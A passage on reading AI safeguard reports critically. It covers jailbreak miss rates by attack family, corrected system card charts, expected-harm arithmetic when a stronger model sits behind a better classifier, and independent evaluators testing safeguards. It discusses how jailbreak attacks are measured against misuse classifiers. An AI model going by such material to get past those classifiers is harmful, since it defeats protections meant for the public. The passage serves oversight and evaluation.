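Launch announcements are even less useful. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as "strong", which answers none of the seven questions. A reader can look for miss rates in the system card or a separate safeguards report.

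The same distinctions apply to cards from OpenAI and Google. For example, the goodness@0.1 score in OpenAI's GPT-4.5 card measured the model's own resistance and combined many jailbreak techniques, so it doesn't show how a classifier performs on each attack family. FAR.AI independently tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only as whole services.

Readers should also note which version of a system card they are using. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several charts that had named Mythos instead of Fable. The same error in a chart of jailbreak results would attribute one model's safeguards to the other.

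### Better scores and release decisions

Wu, Zhang and Yu argued in September 2026 that a deployed system isn't necessarily safer when its safeguard scores improve. For example, if a new classifier cuts the miss rate from 4% to 2%, but the new model behind it gives attackers answers that are three times as harmful, the expected harm per attempt rises by half, from 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 to 0.02 × 3 = 0.06.

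This also explains how Anthropic could release Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 and, three weeks later, hold back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Amodei said this was because the classifiers weren't yet good enough for *more capable* models, and the same classifier can be adequate for one model but not for the next.

The statement is fairly credible as a judgment about the classifiers, because delaying a product costs the company money, but it can't replace test results. It doesn't identify which families cause concern, establish a particular miss rate, or show that Fable 5.2's safeguards have failed.

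When releases resume, Anthropic may say that its classifiers now meet the standard. The important things for readers to check are then whether Anthropic set the standard before running the tests, and whether results improved on the worst novel attack family or only on average.

Outsiders may be able to help with that check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. With that access, an evaluator could compare the list of attack families with the training data, look for bad results left out of the published report, and reserve a new family for the final test.
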